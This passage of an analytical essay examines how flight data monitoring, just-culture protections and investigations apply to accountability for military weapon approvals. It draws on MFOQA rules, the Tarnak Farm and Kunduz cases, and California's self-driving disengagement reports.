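To compute a rate, the analysts would need every proposal, including those that the operator rejected or called off. They would also have to note each software update, because a new version with clearer images might shorten approval times without reducing scrutiny, and a trend that spanned the update would be misleading.

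It would be easier to start by counting skipped steps. Recorded data showed that the Gulfstream's pilots had not completed a control check, so the NTSB did not need to decide how many seconds the check should take. If procedure requires an operator to open the sensor feed or consult a second source before approving a target, the software can count every approval made without that step.

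## Flight data monitoring in air forces

Military pilots have no union to bargain over flight data, and the commander who receives the data can also order punishment. Armed forces that wanted to copy the airlines' method therefore had to protect crews by other means. The US version, Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA), now covers some armed aircraft and drones as well as transports.

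### From a recommendation to a duty

In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged the services to make full use of flight recorders, according to *Aviation Safety* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The services' safety chiefs endorsed flight data monitoring in 2000 and asked for full funding. A year later, the Air Force had collected data from nearly 11,000 flights since 1994 but had only just hired a contractor whose software could process the data. The Navy had tried the method on one transport aircraft, the C-2, and was still debating whether to use it for training or for enforcing rules that protected expensive aircraft.

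GAO attributed the delay partly to money, since monitoring competed for funding with needs such as engine repairs. Few people in the Pentagon were in a position to push for monitoring. After staff cuts, one person in the Office of the Secretary of Defense handled aviation safety, along with fire services, traffic and workplace safety.

In May 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve preventable accidents within two years. Aviation Today (2006) reported that Navy officials hoped flight data monitoring would reduce accidents caused by human error. On 11 October 2005 the Pentagon issued a memo on how the services should run Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA) and how they could use the data.

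The memo stayed in force until April 2017, when the Department of Defense replaced it with *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017), usually cited as DoD Instruction 6055.19. The instruction requires every service to monitor flight data. New crewed aircraft and new drones in Group 3 and above, broadly those weighing more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), must be able to supply the data. The services must also add monitoring to existing aircraft, unless a cost-benefit analysis supports exempting a type.

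### What commanders may not do with the data

According to Grasky and Cortés (2016), in *Control before performance in Air Combat Command safety*, the 2005 memo barred the services from using the data to monitor crews for the purpose of starting punitive or adverse action, except in cases of suspected "willful disregard of regulations and procedures". That wording did not stop a service from tracking individual pilots for other purposes, such as training.

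The 2017 instruction bars the services from using the data to take adverse action against anyone, or to monitor people in order to downgrade or remove their qualifications. Sending someone for extra training does not count as adverse. The protection ends if the data indicate an "intentional disregard for safety" or an intentionally false statement. The Department of Defense defines such disregard as a conscious decision to depart from directives or the flight manual for any purpose other than preserving the aircraft or personnel.

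The Air Force's own rules are stricter. They forbid commanders to use the data to monitor anyone's performance, and they list the banned penalties, which range from a letter of counselling to judicial action. These rules appear in the edition that Air Mobility Command (2026), which runs the transport and tanker fleets, issued with its own additions. To judge whether someone intentionally disregarded safety, the rules suggest asking whether another person with similar training and skill would have done the same in that situation.

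If the data still indicate intentional disregard after further analysis or an interview, the wing's chief of safety and its leaders decide what to do, and can order an investigation or take administrative action. The Air Force Safety Center, which runs the programme, stops analysing the flight but may give the investigator the raw data. A crew's own superiors therefore decide whether the protection applies. Safety privilege, the legal protection for statements given to military accident investigators, does not cover flight files either.

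A separate law, section 2254a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Data files of military flight operations quality assurance systems*), allows the Secretary of Defense to exempt MFOQA information from freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary must first determine in writing that the information is sensitive and concerns military aircraft, units or aircrew, and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for withholding the information. The Secretary may therefore withhold it even if these considerations are evenly balanced.

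The exemption can cover raw data and any analysis derived from them. Anyone may ask to see the Secretary's determination and the reasons for withholding the data. The law defines a data file broadly enough that engagement records might qualify if a service collected them through its MFOQA system.

### The Air Force programme

Segura's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* lists 14 participating fleets, including the F-15, some F-16s, the B-1B bomber, the AC-130J gunship and the MQ-9, a drone that can carry missiles. The F-22, F-35 and B-52 are not on the list. Segura puts the monthly volume at more than 37,000 flights by 2,200 aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center's overview of the programme, also titled *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance*, gives 22,000 flights by 2,600 aircraft. Neither source gives those fleets' total number of flights, so readers cannot tell what share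 the analysts see.

The two accounts also differ on whether fleets must take part. The Safety Center says the Pentagon's instruction requires every fleet in every service to have a programme, while Segura calls MFOQA "not a mandatory program". Segura's description is closer to how the Air Force treats individual fleets. A fleet can join only if its aircraft record enough good-quality parameters and analysts can routinely obtain the data in unclassified form and translate them.

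The command responsible for an aircraft type can also exclude it. The Air Force's rules give each type points for its price, remaining service life, fatality rate, accident rate and the cost of adding monitoring. The rules call for monitoring if the total is 20 or more, and let the command forgo it if the total is 12 or less. On the rules' sample figures, the A-10 attack aircraft would get six points for price, fatality rate and accident rate combined, so the result would depend on the other two criteria. A drone that cost less than $25 million and had no fatal accidents would get the minimum of one point each for price and fatality rate.

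None of the five criteria concerns what an aircraft's weapons hit. A command may also decline monitoring even when the analysis supports it, provided it explains the decision in writing. The Pentagon's instruction contains no such exception.

Former instructor and evaluator pilots analyse the data under contract to the Safety Center and write monthly reports for crews, commanders and safety officers. Commanders can also look up 12 months of trends for each fleet and ask for a custom analysis. Krouse's *So, What Can I Do With MFOQA Analysis?* gives examples of what the analysts look for, such as unstable approaches after spring thunderstorms, flaps extended at too high a speed, and terrain warnings on the approach to Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany. Krouse adds that commanders can use the software to see whether crews are growing too comfortable with the risks of a mission. An auditor looking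 for operators who had gradually stopped scrutinising targets would need a similar measure.

As at airlines, analysts sometimes have to ask a crew what happened. The software flagged attempted takeoffs by several KC-135 tankers because the speedbrake handle appeared to be out of position. One crew told the analysts they were sure the handle had been in place, and maintenance staff then found a defective sensor. The analysts, who might have blamed the crews without that conversation, removed the event from the database.

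Someone has to find out who was flying before making such a call. The flight data used for analysis contain no names, but a command can match a file with its records of who flew. In Air Mobility Command, the analyst contacts the aircraft's commander if the head of the office approves, and only those two know the reason for the contact. Airlines that follow the FAA's sample plan soon delete the details needed for such a match.

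The Air Force offers little public evidence of MFOQA's results. The programme's manager, Margaret Moore, credits it with "numerous saves" over 20 years, but Segura's article gives no number or details.

### The Navy programme

The Navy and Marine Corps designed MFOQA mainly as a tool for squadrons, where a crew could replay a flight on a computer soon after landing. Kurt Garbow, a Navy safety official, told Aviation Today that there was "no intent to strike the names" and that the Navy might track the performance of individual pilots.

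A later privacy notice, the Department of the Navy's *DON Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* (2011), lists names among the records. Its stated purpose includes tracking pilot and crew performance to find hazards before they cause accidents. The Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft, kept the main database. Squadron-level servers deleted personal details after 90 days, and the Navy destroyed the records after seven years. The 2017 instruction later required all the services to collect identity-protected data.

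In the Navy's early trials, one work centre at a helicopter training squadron in San Diego cut the labour for check flights after maintenance from 81.5 hours to 19.4. A Marine fighter squadron saved about eight hours in tracing an engine's loss of power. The Navy chose to look for maintenance savings because it expected them to give an immediate return, so these results provide little evidence about whether crews flew more safely.

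Another case from San Diego is more useful for judging a person's actions. A pilot reported that a helicopter's rotor speed was outside its limits during a test. The recorded data showed that the pilot had unknowingly moved the controls too little for the test to be valid. The helicopter passed on a second flight. The data corrected an honest but mistaken account, and an auditor would hope for the same if a weapons operator misremembered how long they had studied a target.

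The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) took its evidence about crews from airlines. It reported that after Delta introduced monitoring, the number of times crews flew too fast with the flaps extended fell from 46 to 10 a quarter. The account does not include a comparison group or the number of flights Delta made each quarter.

Accident rates would not show whether military monitoring works either, because they fell while MFOQA, the military's flight data monitoring programme, was still on trial. By late 2005, serious accidents had already fallen by 20 per cent in the Navy and 46 per cent in the Marine Corps.

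### A rule without enforcement

In its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020), the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, created by Congress, found that Instruction 6055.19, which had made monitoring a duty three years earlier, "has not been and currently is not enforced across the Department". The commission examined more than 6,000 accidents outside combat between 2013 and 2018, which killed 198 people. It proposed a Joint Safety Council, reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to set standards and analyse data from all the services.

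Congress wrote the council into law in December 2021. The following June, Defense One's *As More Aviation Accidents Pile Up, Key Safety Recommendations Remain Undone* (2022) reported that no senior Pentagon leader was yet responsible for helping lower-level safety officials prevent accidents. Accidents reached a six-year high in fiscal year 2024 before falling in 2025. The Pentagon has since set up an Aviation Mishap Task Force that includes the council, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

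Britain also found that a weak requirement achieved little. It had required explicit consideration of flight data monitoring in each military aircraft's safety case, the argument that the aircraft is safe to operate. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, concluded that this had not brought the armed forces closer to civil practice. In 2021 it issued *Regulatory Article (RA) 1208* (2021), which directly requires the people responsible for the safety of military flying to introduce and maintain a monitoring programme for aircraft fitted with a flight data recorder.

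The British rule applies to aircraft that already have a recorder, whereas the US instruction requires the services to build recording into new ones. But the British rule is set by a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and binds individual duty holders, while the US instruction leaves each service to implement its own programme. In 2023 the Authority clarified the requirements for drones, exempted development flying and added provisions for aircraft whose data are impractical to collect or use routinely. For guidance, the rule refers to the UK civil regulator's handbook on flight data monitoring, which covers confidentiality agreements with crews.

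The Dutch air force had started monitoring its F-16s by 2012, according to Grasky and Cortés. The US Air Force Safety Center also analyses data for some countries that buy American aircraft. That gives a small air force access to experienced analysts but lets another government see how its crews fly.

### Combat sorties and weapon release

The Pentagon's instruction neither excludes combat sorties from monitoring nor specifically requires the services to include them. It clearly covers drones from Group 3 upward, which leaves out many of the small ones that infantry units carry. Neither the instruction nor the Air Force's chapter on MFOQA mentions weapon release. The MQ-9's place on the Air Force's list therefore shows that analysts study how crews fly it, but not that they receive data from strikes or examine how crews choose targets.

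The need for unclassified data makes it less likely that they do, because sensor images and target information from a strike would often be classified. In 2006 the Navy already expected to separate classified mission data from unclassified maintenance data. Its technical lead, David Haas, also pointed out that airliners fly well-defined profiles while military aircraft may fly extreme ones in combat, which makes acceptable flying much harder to define.

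In a separate programme, the Line Operations Safety Audit, Air Mobility Command sends trained observers on real missions, including in the Middle East, to note hazards and errors without recording names. Each observer makes 12 to 14 observations over six to eight weeks. An aircraft commander can refuse an observer for any reason, so the crews most in need of scrutiny may avoid it. The missions are transport and refuelling flights, whose crews do not select targets.

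If an air force extended monitoring to weapon approvals, the exception for intentional disregard would cause a problem. Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator who knowingly skipped a required look at the sensor feed to save time could lose protection, while one who opened the feed but barely looked would probably keep it, because the record would show no departure from procedure.

The Air Force asks what a similar person would have done, and that question could help the operator who skipped the step. If most of a squadron skipped it under the same pressure, a commander would have grounds to treat it as a problem with training or workload. But analysts would have to count approvals across the whole squadron before anyone questioned a particular operator. Otherwise, the commander might punish one person for a common habit.

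## Protected safety data and criminal liability

People who expect punishment for a mistake have good reason to hide it. Aviation tries to remove that reason through just culture, a rule that protects people from punishment for honest errors but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Safety staff need people to report errors that no sensor caught, explain what they were thinking, and leave the recorders switched on. People are more willing to do so if the information won't be used to discipline them.

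*Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes two cases in which people without that assurance withheld information soon after a prosecution. After Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss, incident reports fell by half. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people and used it in a manslaughter case against the pilots. Other pilots soon began disabling the voice recorders on their own flights, and the country changed its law to restrict the use of recordings. Neither case shows that accidents became more frequent, which would be much harder to establish.

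The argument is weaker for a weapon that logs every engagement automatically, because the operator doesn't choose whether to report. A military can also order its personnel to keep a recorder running and can punish them for tampering with it. But it can't force anyone to give a frank account of what they believed. After the Asiana 214 crash, investigators had to interview the pilot to learn why he had let the speed fall. A weapons operator who fears prosecution may refuse to be interviewed.

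### Where protection ends

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes just culture, the principle that people should not be punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", a legal duty in civil aviation. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff must report significant safety events within 72 hours. Their employers may not penalise them, or anyone else mentioned in a report, because of its contents. Authorities may not use the report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. They also must not bring legal proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that they know about only from the report.

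The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional care, if they cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. National criminal law can override the bar on proceedings. Even where the bar applies, a prosecutor who learns of the same event from a passenger can act on it.

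ICAO's Annex 13 protects witness statements on the same terms as cockpit recordings. Annex 19, on safety management, covers information that airlines and regulators gather in ordinary operations. It bars countries from using protected safety information against employees in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings. A country may make an exception if the facts point to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime under its own law, or if an authority finds that justice requires release and that this need outweighs the damage to safety reporting.

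None of these rules covers military aircraft, although the US rules on military flight data also withdraw protection for intentional disregard for safety. These rules also don't protect people who supervise automation on the road, such as the Uber test driver whom Arizona prosecutors charged after a fatal 2018 crash.

Protecting safety data can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Before the FAA settled its rules on routine flight data, AVweb warned that a ban on using the data to prosecute pilots would probably also stop pilots from using them to prove their innocence. A weapons operator could likewise be barred from using a log that showed a careful search witnesses had not seen.

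### Who decides what is culpable

Someone must still decide which errors are honest, and Dekker argues that who decides matters more than how the rule is worded. Organisations often use a list of questions, such as whether the person knowingly broke a procedure. But workers routinely adapt procedures because written instructions don't fit every situation, so someone has to judge whether a particular departure was reasonable. Terms such as "gross negligence" require similar judgments.

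Dekker describes a surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths could also point to a hospital that had no quality control and left the surgeon to operate with medical students instead of junior doctors. A prosecutor looking for a crime and a hospital manager looking for a staffing problem could each find evidence.

Dekker goes too far in claiming that culpability is always socially constructed and never lies in the act itself. An operator who knowingly fires on prisoners is culpable because of the act. But the claim fits the operator who approved a target after four seconds, because people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether that was reckless.

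In *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, a thesis on the EU regulation, Langejan (2023) found it unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. The European Union Agency for Railways' declaration on just culture (2022) asks organisations to define the process for judging unacceptable behaviour and to say who takes part in it.

In some countries, a judge of instruction reviews a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead and can consider how prosecution would affect safety. Others place a prosecutor with aviation experience inside the regulator. Dekker warns that such a regulator may prefer to blame a pilot if its own poor oversight contributed to the accident. A military commander who set an operator's pace of work and then decides whether to punish that operator has the same conflict of interest.

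### Two inquiries after a US military accident

The US Air Force holds two inquiries after a serious aircraft accident to separate learning from blame. First, a safety investigation board investigates solely to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not use their statements to punish them. An accident investigation board then writes a public report and collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and possible disciplinary action.

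The safety board gives the accident board its factual material, including maintenance records, photographs, flight data and the names of witnesses. It keeps the confidential statements and its own deliberations, conclusions and recommendations, which safety privilege excludes from disciplinary and court proceedings. The accident board must interview the witnesses again, and this time they can refuse to incriminate themselves. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could also withhold confidential statements requested under freedom-of-information law.

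The privilege holds even against civilian investigators who join a military safety inquiry. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) bars the services from giving these investigators witness statements or the board's analysis, and bars the FAA's representatives from joining a related enforcement action. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet on investigations, witness statements in the NTSB's own investigations are not privileged, and the relevant parts go into the public record.

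The arrangement protects people's statements far better than machine records. An engagement log would count as factual material, so a safety board could pass it to the accident board, and a commander could use it as evidence. The operator's explanation of the log would stay confidential. The public can therefore get a worse account than the military has, because the accident board may have to explain the same four-second approval without knowing why the operator hurried.

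For friendly fire, Pentagon policy calls for a legal investigation, whose findings can lead to charges.

### Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were training with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp near Kandahar in Afghanistan. Two US F-16s flew past on their way back from a patrol. Major Harry Schmidt, in the second aircraft, mistook the firing for an attack and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb. It killed four of the Canadians and injured eight.

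Canada set up its own inquiry, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, whose *Chronology of Events* gives the following times in Greenwich Mean Time. The controller was aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs others, and Major William Umbach was leading the two F-16s.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with the 20 mm cannon |
| 21:23:42 | The controller tells the pilots to stand by |
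| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly |
| 21:24:50 | The Canadians fire their last anti-tank round; the plume shows on Umbach's video |
| 21:25:00 | The controller says to hold fire and asks for more details |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports artillery firing at them and declares self-defence |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases the bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits |
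| 21:26:11 | The controller tells the pilots to disengage because there are friendly forces at Kandahar |

The recordings established that the controller had told the pilots to hold fire 39 seconds before the bomb left the aircraft. They also partly supported the defence, because a real rocket had been fired 14 seconds before Schmidt declared self-defence. They could not show whether Schmidt had taken in the instruction, or whether he sincerely believed that the soldiers were shooting at the aircraft.

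Accounts also differ on the time between the declaration of self-defence and the bomb's release. The Canadian chronology gives 35 seconds. Air Force Magazine's *“Friendly Fire” Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004), a collection of its news items on the case, summarises a US Central Command report that puts the interval at about five seconds. CNN's *Air Force Released Video of Friendly Fire Accident* (2003) reported that Schmidt took 20 seconds to line up the target. The Canadian figure is the most credible, because the controller acknowledged Schmidt's call and Umbach gave a reminder about weapon settings before the release, and those exchanges would hardly fit into five seconds. The difference matters in judging whether Schmidt had time to reconsider.

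#### How investigators and prosecutors used the recordings

The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry reports that the US-led coalition board and the Canadian board agreed to exchange only raw evidence, so that each would reach its own conclusions. The Canadians received recorded radio transmissions and sensitive imagery from the coalition board. They had questions for the pilots but did not know whether the pilots would agree to appear, so they gathered evidence elsewhere.

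Investigation and prosecution were not separate, because Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who led the coalition board with a Canadian general, later filed the charges. In September 2002 the Air Force charged both pilots with four counts of involuntary manslaughter, eight of assault, and dereliction of duty. They faced up to 64 years in prison.

Prosecutors played the cockpit recordings at a hearing in January 2003. Fox News reported that defence lawyers called the video misleading because it left out long stretches in which the pilots tried to find out whether the troops were allies. A full, sealed copy would have let an independent expert check that claim.

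The hearing officer found enough evidence for a trial but advised against one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial*. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who had authority over the case, reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and supported his request to retire. The Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots* reports that Carlson offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander decides the case without a trial. Schmidt demanded a court-martial, and Carlson sent only the dereliction charge to trial, according to the Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial*.

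A year later Schmidt dropped the demand for a trial. Carlson then found Schmidt guilty of dereliction and imposed a reprimand and a fine of $5,672. In the reprimand, Carlson accused Schmidt of ignoring a direct order and using self-defence as a pretext for the attack, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Schmidt appealed and lost. A federal judge later ruled that the Air Force was entitled to publish the reprimand because the public interest outweighed Schmidt's privacy, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

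#### Who should have answered for the bombing

Everyone could hear Umbach say, "Let's just make sure that it's not friendlies, that's all," but Schmidt's lawyers disputed what he meant. The reprimand shortened the remark to "make sure it's not friendlies" and treated it as a warning that Schmidt had failed to heed. In *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment*, Gittins, Moushon and Key (2004) argued that it was a general remark, and that Carlson had separately reprimanded Umbach for giving "no direction". They also said Sargeant had testified that he was not accusing Schmidt of using self-defence as a pretext.

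The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry placed the immediate fault with the two pilots. It concluded that the Canadians' weapons posed no threat at the height the F-16s had been flying, and that the pilots did not follow published procedures for responding to a threat. But its *Detailed Findings* also criticised the squadron's planning, which had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack. Neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew about the firing range. The Central Command report found confusion about who was in charge of the deployed squadron.

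These findings support holding Schmidt responsible for a hasty attack, but they also suggest that a better briefing might have prevented it. The defence complained that the Air Force had treated command failings as irrelevant. It also objected that Hal Hornburg, the general who would hear the final appeal, had overseen the policy of giving pilots amphetamines on long missions, which it said had affected Schmidt's judgment. Dekker's warning about regulators applies here too, because whatever the drugs' effect, Hornburg was reviewing a case in which the defence had blamed his own decisions.

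A just-culture rule might not have changed the outcome. Carlson called the bombing "willful misconduct", which would end protection under the EU regulation, while Schmidt's lawyers called it an honest mistake, which would not. The pilots' former commander, Colonel David Nichols, warned that punishing Schmidt would make other pilots hesitate in combat. That concern is reasonable when the threat is real, but in this case hesitation would have saved four lives.

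### Duties that a state cannot waive

A military cannot promise its personnel complete protection from prosecution. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, every state must search for people suspected of committing or ordering grave breaches, whatever their nationality. It must bring them before its own courts or hand them over to another state that has a case against them. Grave breaches include wilful killing of people the Conventions protect, such as prisoners, wounded soldiers and civilians in enemy hands.

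A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions extends the duty to prosecute to certain attacks in battle, including wilful attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause excessive civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but for states that have, it makes the duty directly relevant to remote and automated targeting.

An honest mistake is not a grave breach, so in principle the duty to prosecute fits with just culture's exception for wilful acts. Recklessness is harder to fit because the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol treats it as wilful in some cases, which could include an operator who approves targets without caring whether they are civilians. That operator's approval log might look much like that of someone who was tired or badly trained. A prosecutor would need more evidence to tell them apart, and an absolute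 privilege might prevent the prosecutor from obtaining it.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for war crimes by people under their control if they knew of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court extends this to military commanders who should have known. Routine monitoring could supply that knowledge. If a monthly report showed that a unit was repeatedly approving attacks on people whom its own screens marked as civilians, the commander could not plead ignorance. Even if names were removed from the data, the commander would still have a duty to find out who was responsible. A commander who feared liability might therefore prefer not to collect such reports.

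### The Kunduz hospital attack

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130U gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 medical workers, patients and other civilians. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the coordinates of places they were forbidden to strike, according to Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016). A failing satellite antenna also stopped the aircraft from sending live video to units on the ground.

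The crew's conversations show that the officer directing the gunship's fire had doubts. The Washington Times (2016) reported that this officer saw no threat from the buildings and talked of attacking only nine people walking in the compound, but the controller on the ground insisted on destroying it. The ground commander had the coordinates of the intended target but never asked the crew to compare them with those of the building they were circling. Hospital staff called a US operations centre during the attack. The centre could have ordered a ceasefire after 22 minutes but did not.

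Central Command took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. The measures included reprimands, removal from command and retraining. General Joseph Votel, its commander, said the attack was not a war crime because the people involved had not known they were striking a hospital. Doctors Without Borders called for an independent international inquiry, arguing that the US military should not judge its own conduct.

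Ten times as many people died at Kunduz as at Tarnak Farm, yet only the pilots at Tarnak Farm faced criminal charges. One possible reason is that the Tarnak Farm recordings tied the decision to one pilot who had just heard an instruction to hold fire. At Kunduz, the crew, the controller, the ground commander and the operations centre each had part of the information. Spreading a decision over many people may lower the risk of prosecution without making the attack more careful. It also increases an auditor's need for records of their conversations as well as the final command to fire.

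### What each compromise gives up

Nobody can promise operators complete protection and also guarantee that prosecutors will see every sign of a war crime. The most workable compromise is to protect what people say to safety staff and leave the machine's record open to prosecutors, though this has drawbacks for both sides.

A military could do this with two separate data streams. A safety office would hold confidential interviews and trend analysis, and an independent inspector would keep a sealed copy of every engagement log. In the hypothetical engagement, a prosecutor could see that the operator had looked at the sensor feed for four seconds, but not the operator's admission to a safety analyst that they had stopped checking vans weeks earlier. Some reckless operators would escape conviction because such an admission would be the only proof of their state of mind. Honest operators would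 still work knowing that a prosecutor might one day examine the logs of their decisions. If the commander also heard about the admission, the law on command responsibility could require a separate inquiry, and witnesses might then doubt the promise of confidentiality.

Another possibility is to protect only near misses, such as an approval that a supervisor cancels before the weapon strikes. This would encourage people to report errors while there was still time to correct them, and it would have covered the Dutch controllers. But it would make protection depend on luck. Grasky and Cortés point out that an aircraft whose tail almost scrapes the runway may have flown just like one whose tail touches it. Likewise, if software is wrong 5 times in 100, an operator who approves everything without looking behaves the same way all 100 times but would harm the wrong people in only five. The rule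 would also give a unit a reason not to find out who was in the van, since a strike with no known victims would still look like a success. And it would need an exception for deliberate attacks on civilians that missed.

A judge could instead decide when to release protected material, weighing the benefit of disclosure against the harm to safety work, as under Annex 13. That would take the decision away from a commander who might share the blame, and it would let a prosecutor obtain a confidential statement when the log alone could not show whether an operator was reckless. But operators would not know before an interview whether a judge would later release what they said. The judge would need security clearance and expert advice on weapons. Someone would also have to ask for the material, and the relatives of the people in the van might not know it existed.

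## California's disengagement reports

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results.

### What companies had to report

The state legislature allowed this kind of testing in 2012, and the DMV issued its first rules two years later. A test driver had to sit behind the wheel, monitor the car and be able to take control at once. A switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". A company did not have to count it when a driver turned the automation off at the end of a shift. In 2018 the DMV began to allow testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and extended the definition to those cars.

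The later version of the rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to describe each disengagement in language a non-technical person could understand. They also gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. An entry might explain that a test driver on a city street took over because the car was slow to brake for a cyclist. Separately, companies reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

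The original 2014 rule, which appears in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), required companies to report how long the driver took to assume control after an alert. The later version does not. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the DMV also stopped asking whether a disengagement was part of a planned test and dropped a proposed question about the type of incident that the takeover had prevented. An auditor would have wanted to know both how quickly the driver took over and how serious an incident that prevented.

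### Baidu and Waymo in 2019

Journalists usually divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. In the reports for the year to 30 November 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first and Waymo, Google's sister company, came second. The Robot Report published the figures.

| Company | Miles in 2019 | Disengagements in 2019 | Miles per disengagement in 2019 | Miles per disengagement in 2018 |
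|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 206 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,017 |

Some Chinese media treated this as a triumph, as Chiu reported in *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* But Baidu's figure came from only four cars, according to TechNode (2020), while VentureBeat reported that Waymo had used 153 cars and 268 drivers. Three more disengagements that year would have put Baidu behind Waymo. At exactly Waymo's rate, Baidu's cars would have been expected to disengage about eight times over that distance, with a 29 per cent chance of six or fewer disengagements.

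The two companies used different criteria for counting disengagements and drove on different roads, so more data would not have made the ranking reliable. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Chiu that there was no standard for when a driver should disengage and that each company decided for itself. Apple's figures suggest how much this could matter. In 2018 Apple reported a disengagement every 1.1 miles, or about 72,000 over 79,745 miles. That was roughly half of the 145,402 that all companies together reported, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*. A year later Apple reported one every 118 miles. It may have improved a hundredfold in a year, but it more likely changed what it counted.

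### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity during which an event could happen, such as miles driven. California's reports included miles, so they were more useful than a count of disengagements alone. But a mile on an empty freeway gives a driver far fewer reasons to take over than a mile in central San Francisco. Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles, so nobody could calculate separate rates for city streets and freeways.

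A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two companies each drive 400,000 miles.

| Company | City miles | City disengagements | Freeway miles | Freeway disengagements | Overall miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320,000 | 32 | 80,000 | 2 | 11,765 |
| B | 80,000 | 10 | 320,000 | 10 | 20,000 |

Company A drives more miles per disengagement than Company B both in the city (10,000 against 8,000) and on freeways (40,000 against 32,000). B's overall figure is still much higher because B drives mostly on freeways, where disengagements are rarer. Differences in weather and time of day can distort a comparison in the same way.

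Companies also left out much of their driving, since they did not have to report simulation, tests on private roads or tests in other states. Waymo said most of its large-scale driving took place in Phoenix and it used California mainly for engineering development. The reports also excluded cars in commercial service, which was a large omission by February 2026. Companies had logged about 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Waymo, the only company running a commercial service, had driven 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

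### A reward for not intervening

The test driver's temperament also affected the disengagement rate. Suppose two identical cars each meet 20 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles and would crash in two of them without intervention. A cautious driver who takes over all 20 times records one disengagement every 5,000 miles. A tolerant driver who waits to see what the car will do, and takes over only in the two dangerous situations, records one every 50,000 miles. The second car looks ten times better, although its driver left less time to prevent both crashes. A company could have improved its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, and the reports would not have shown whether any company did.

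Counting every disengagement equally also hides the serious ones. In October 2021 a rounding error shut down the software of a test car run by Pony.ai, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. In a ranking, that shutdown would count the same as a driver taking over as a precaution near a school.

The companies knew all this, but they promoted the metric when their results were good. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved. A year later, after Baidu had overtaken it, Waymo said that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reports that Kyle Vogt, the founder of Waymo's rival Cruise, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". The Robot Report noted that in early 2021 Cruise advertised an average of one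 reportable disengagement every 28,520 miles.

### What researchers learned from the reports

The DMV never meant the reports for comparing companies, and it said so again when it published them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the problem began when people used monitoring data to answer a question the data weren't collected to answer. According to the paper, data can support a comparison only if they match the claim in what they measure, the exposure, the driving conditions and the way companies capture events, and California's reports fell short on all four.

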